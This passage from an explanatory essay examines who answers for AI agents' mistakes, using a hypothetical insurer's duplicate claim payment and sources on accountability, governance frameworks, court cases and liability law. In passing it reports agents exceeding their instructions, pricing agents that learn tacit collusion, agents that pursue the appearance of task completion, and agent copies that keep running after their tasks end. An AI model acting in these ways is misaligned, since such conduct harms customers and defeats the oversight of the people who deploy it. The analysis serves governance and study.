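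Reid and colleagues think management structures designed for people are a reasonable starting point, but leave open whether agents will eventually need their own. In the meantime, the insurer can try different team structures because they are easy to reverse. It has much less reason to experiment with letting one agent both propose and approve a payment.

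## Accountability and responsibility

Someone has to answer for payments that go wrong, however the insurer arranges its agents. In the O'Reilly essay, Akidau proposes identifying that person by following the delegation chain from the agent's action back to the human who authorised the task. He wants a name, a decision and a reason, so knowing that an API key belongs to the engineering team is not enough.

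This works well when one person made one bad decision. But suppose the insurer pays a customer €1,900 in May for a stolen bicycle, having already paid her for the same bicycle in March. Four things contributed:

- The head of claims told the engineers to have the agent settle simple theft claims quickly, but never defined "simple".
- The engineer who wrote the agent's instructions left out a check for earlier claims.
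- The old model usually made that check anyway, but in April the supplier replaced it with a version that rarely does.
- The payment needed approval because it was above €500, and a clerk with a long queue approved it in eight seconds.

If any one of these had gone differently, the insurer would probably not have paid twice.

### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed this definition while studying the institutions of the European Union, but it is widely applicable.

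A forum can be a manager, an auditor, a court or a parliament, and it need not be the party that gave the actor its task. The clerk answers to her manager, while the insurer answers to courts and regulators that never asked it to sell insurance. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens does not require the forum to punish anyone, but without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only supplying information.

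Several related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability. For the second bicycle payment, they lead to different answers:

| Idea | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | What led to the payment? | All four contributions |
| Traceability | Can the insurer connect the payment to an instance, people and versions? | Yes, if its records are complete |
| Legal liability | Does anyone owe compensation? | Possibly nobody, since the insurer lost its own money and the supplier's contract may exclude such losses |
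| Accountability | Who has to explain the payment, to whom, and at what risk? | Whoever the insurer made answerable for it |

Finding the cause is one part of holding someone to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists establishing facts, assigning causality, applying standards of conduct and being able to impose sanctions. Perfect logs would let an insurer do only the first two.

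Bovens also separates accountability from transparency and control. Even if the insurer published every decision its agents made, nobody would be accountable unless some forum examined the decisions and could act on what it found. The €500 limit is a form of control because it restricts the agent beforehand without requiring anyone to explain the agent's actions. Accountability concerns past actions, although people who expect to face questions later may take more care now.

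### Can an agent be accountable?

A claims agent appears to meet some of Bovens's conditions, because it acts and will answer questions about its actions. But its answers are unreliable, and it has no job or savings to lose. Reid and colleagues consider whether companies could assess an agent as they would an apprentice, by letting it build a record of good work instead of approving it once in advance. They think this might help risk assessors, but note that an AI "is not sanctionable", so its accountability would not match an apprentice's.

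Bovens counts organisations as actors, so not being human isn't what prevents an AI agent from being held accountable. A company can pay a fine, lose customers and send a director to answer questions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal to amend the law to recognise computer programs as agents in the legal sense. A legislature could go further and require every AI agent to have its own fund for compensating victims. This might make it easier for customers to collect what they are owed, but the money would still come from whoever ran the agent. If the law limited claims to the fund, a company could also put very little money in a risky agent's fund and leave victims to bear the remaining loss.

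The insurer can and should correct the agent's instructions after the second payment, but doing so does not give the customer, the board or a regulator anyone to question. For now, accountability has to rest with the people and organisations behind the agent.

### Following the chain to a name

The delegation chain for the second bicycle payment goes back from the agent to the clerk and then to the head of claims. The engineer and the supplier are not in the chain because they gave the agent no authority, although they influenced how it used the authority it had.

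Akidau's method is therefore useful for finding the person who authorised the task, but that person may have had the least influence over the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

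The clerk may still deserve some blame, depending on whether the approval request showed the March payment, how much time she had, and whether she could have refused without getting into trouble for slowing the queue. If the request showed only a name and an amount, even a careful clerk would have approved it.

Bovens describes a long-standing difficulty in assigning responsibility, called the problem of many hands, although Akidau writes that responsibility is "well-defined" for human employees. Policies pass through committees and across many desks, and people often leave before anyone discovers that their ideas worked badly. Bovens calls the result an interplay between "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Agents add to this problem because a supplier can change an agent's behaviour overnight, and someone who writes one sentence in a prompt can affect thousands of decisions.

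Better records solve only part of the problem. Reid and colleagues give three reasons an investigator may fail to find which agent caused a harm. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but make the decisive step hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They call this diffuse causation, and conclude that an investigator can attribute such a harm only to the whole group of agents involved. The second bicycle payment is similar, except that most of the contributors were people.

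Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. At the insurer, they would work like this:

| Strategy | Who answers for the second payment | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The insurer as a whole | Outsiders need not work out who did what | Nobody inside may feel obliged to change anything |
| Hierarchical | The most senior person, who then questions those below | There is always someone to ask | Senior people may take blame for things they could not prevent |
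| Collective | Any member of the organisation | It is quick | It treats the head of claims and a junior clerk alike |
| Individual | Each person, for their own contribution | It is the fairest | It needs detailed evidence about everyone |

Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate form when a forum has to pass judgement, but notes that courts often hold the organisation responsible instead. The insurer can use both forms by answering to the customer as a company and then examining each person's part internally.

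The insurer needs more than the delegation chain for that examination. Akidau's complete record would include the model and prompt versions, which show what changed but not who decided to change it. The insurer should also record who approved each version, what they tested and why they accepted the result. Akidau's demand for a name, a decision and a reason would then apply to everyone who shaped the agent, as well as to the clerk who used it.

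### Assigning responsibility in advance

**A named owner.** Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. They suggest basing accountability on roles the organisation assigns beforehand, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. If the insurer had made the head of claims the agent's owner, she would have to explain the second payment even though the engineer and the supplier contributed to it.

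The owner needs enough power over the agent to justify holding her accountable for it. She should receive notice of model updates, be able to pause the agent and have a budget for testing it. Without these, she would be a crumple zone like the clerk, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. A manager who nominally owns 300 agents could not give useful answers about any of them. The insurer also has to name a successor when an owner leaves, or the agent will keep working with nobody answerable for it.

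Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends dividing responsibility for AI agents among several teams. Its non-binding *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which it revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, starts from the position that the organisations deploying agents and the people overseeing them remain accountable. Under the framework, leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit their access to data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems.

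IMDA describes a system of three agents that PwC Singapore built to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the development team monitors model changes and manages updates instead of leaving them to users. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. If the insurer had divided the work this way, the development team would have been responsible for assessing the April update, and the clerk would not have had to discover its effects while approving payments.

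PwC's own example describes an arrangement for drafting text but does not measure how well it works. Paying claims leaves less room for correction than drafting text does. Dividing duties can also leave gaps between teams. The engineer might assume the risk team had asked for a check on earlier claims, while the risk team assumed any competent engineer would include one. The use case owner helps because she remains answerable for the whole use case.

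IMDA applies the same thinking to outside companies, including the model developer and the providers of tools and platforms. It recommends that contracts set out who is responsible for what, with terms on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier will not agree to adequate terms, the organisation should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. The insurer could ask its model supplier for 30 days' notice of any update, or for the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get either, in which case it could lower the agent's payment limit after each update until it finishes its own tests.

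The framework is looser than Akidau on an agent's identity, which it says should be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. An insurer that chose a supervising agent or a department would still have to name a responsible person, because an agent cannot be held accountable and a department is not an individual.

**Internal audit.** Owners and teams are actors in Bovens's sense, but they need a forum to answer to. He counts auditors as one. Auditors can examine an organisation and recommend improvements, though they usually depend on someone else to enforce them. The insurer's internal auditors could report to the board instead of the head of claims. Each quarter, they might pick 50 payments and ask the agent's owner who approved the instructions, what the team tested after the last update and how long each approval took. With luck, they would notice the missing definition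 of "simple" before it cost the insurer money.

The auditors should not own the agent themselves, because they would then be examining their own work. An outside auditor can add some independence.

The insurer can combine all three arrangements. Outsiders and the board can then question the owner, the owner can use the division of duties to see whom to question in turn, and auditors can check whether this questioning takes place.

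### What the law says

The law on AI agents is still mostly older law applied to new facts. One small case shows how a tribunal may treat a company that blames its software. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website said the opposite, and the airline refused the refund.

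In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. He did not need to establish which employee had configured the chatbot, so the case is also an example of Bovens's corporate strategy.

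The insurer would probably be in a similar position if its claims agent wrongly told a customer that her policy did not cover theft. But *Moffatt* was decided on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, so it does not make companies liable for every mistake their software makes. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow its decisions. The case also involved a chatbot that gave information rather than an agent that moved money.

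Air Canada provided no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure and inferred that the airline had no better one. A tribunal might likewise believe the customer if an insurer could not produce its agent's logs.

California has gone further by legislating that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A bill called AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail", while the law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

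Both descriptions are fair, because a company can no longer defend itself against a claim by blaming the AI, but it can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the theft-cover case arose in California, the insurer could argue that the supplier's update was partly to blame. The statute does not determine how a court should divide the loss.

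It may be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent's mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in law, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. Many published cases now show agents exceeding their instructions, so a company that runs an agent can hardly be surprised when its own does so.

Suppliers face legal risks too. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court in July 2024 allowed, but did not decide, a claim that a company selling AI recruitment software had acted as the employer's agent. They also describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

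The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for certain damage from defective products, even if they were not negligent, and treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Blycha and colleagues point to Article 7(2), under which a court considers a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale when judging whether the product is defective. This could matter when a supplier changes how a model behaves. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so the insurer could not use it to recover the €1,900.

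A legislature could impose strict liability, making whoever runs an agent liable for the harm it causes, however careful they were. A victim would then not have to prove which of four contributors was negligent. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an open question and warn that companies might avoid agents altogether if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The researchers have an interest in showing that existing arrangements fall short, because they propose a legal registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company.

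### Borrowing from agency law

In law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal and can commit the principal to a deal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses this body of law, along with the economic theory of delegation, to identify four problems with AI agents. The claims agent could raise all of them:

- *Information.* The agent has read the whole claim file, and the clerk has not, so she may not know what to ask.
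- *Authority.* The head of claims asked for quick settlements. It is unclear whether this allowed the agent to skip a check.
- *Loyalty.* A legal agent has to act in the principal's interest. The claims agent may instead do whatever looks most like finishing the task.
- *Delegation.* If the agent passes a fraud check to another company's agent, somebody has to decide who answers for the result.

Agency law is most useful on questions of authority. As *Towards Agentic AI Governance* explains, a principal can grant authority expressly or leave it to be inferred from the circumstances. The insurer cannot rely on the agent to infer that "quickly" does not mean it may pay for the same bicycle twice, so the insurer needs to state more of the agent's authority expressly.

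The comparison is weaker on loyalty, because software, unlike a person, cannot be sued for betraying a principal. Kolt also warns that the usual remedies may fail, since monitoring works poorly when agents act very fast or in surprising ways. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* objects that this approach relies on the common law of countries such as Britain and the United States and leaves out other legal traditions. An insurer in Germany or France, where the law rests on civil codes, could use Kolt's four problems as a checklist but would need to look elsewhere for the legal answers.

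### Where one organisation's reach ends

So far the insurer has controlled every agent. Reid and colleagues call this *singular governance*, the simplest of three tiers they define by the rules that bind the interacting agents. Here, one organisation can give every agent an identity, require complete logs and name an owner for each agent. Attribution may still take work, but the organisation can make it possible.

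In the *federated* tier, agents from several organisations interact under rules they have all accepted, as on a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. If the insurer joins a platform where its claims agent negotiates with repair shops' agents, and a payment goes wrong, the insurer and the shop each have half of the record.

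To join the halves, the platform needs a shared way to identify agents and the parties behind them, and a common log that nobody can alter without being detected. Each organisation also signs the records of its own agents' actions, so the repair shop cannot later change its account of what its agent did.

Even a complete record may not settle who should bear a loss. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong and may already have set the servers aside. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which is the forum in Bovens's sense. The marketplace's members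 have to set up this process, and agree rules on who pays, before a dispute arises. A cooling-off period would also help by letting the manager cancel the deal before it became final.

Some harms in this tier leave no obvious wrongdoer. Reid and colleagues describe sellers' agents that each try to maximise profit and learn separately that undercutting a rival only starts a price war. Prices rise, although nobody told the agents to collude and the agents never exchanged a message. Each delegation chain leads back to a manager who made an ordinary request for higher profits. The sellers gain at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to investigate. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models. They want the marketplace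 to watch for such patterns and to have the power to suspend agents.

The third tier is the *open* environment, where agents meet with no common authority over them. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but an agent run on a private computer has no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals for its more than 1.5 million agents. An agent that cheats in such an environment can return under a new name, so neither the agent nor its owner faces consequences.

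The insurer cannot fix this alone, but it can give its own agents identities that others can check and treat every unknown agent as untrusted. For example, it can pay a repair shop only after confirming the shop's bank account through a separate channel. It also remains answerable for what its agents do there. Reid and colleagues warn that copies of an agent that keep running after their task ends can still be traced to the organisation that first deployed them, even if nobody there still supervises them.

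An organisation chooses to operate in the open tier. If the insurer lets its claims agent deal with unknown agents, the person who approved that decision can be required to explain it, even when nobody can identify the other agent.
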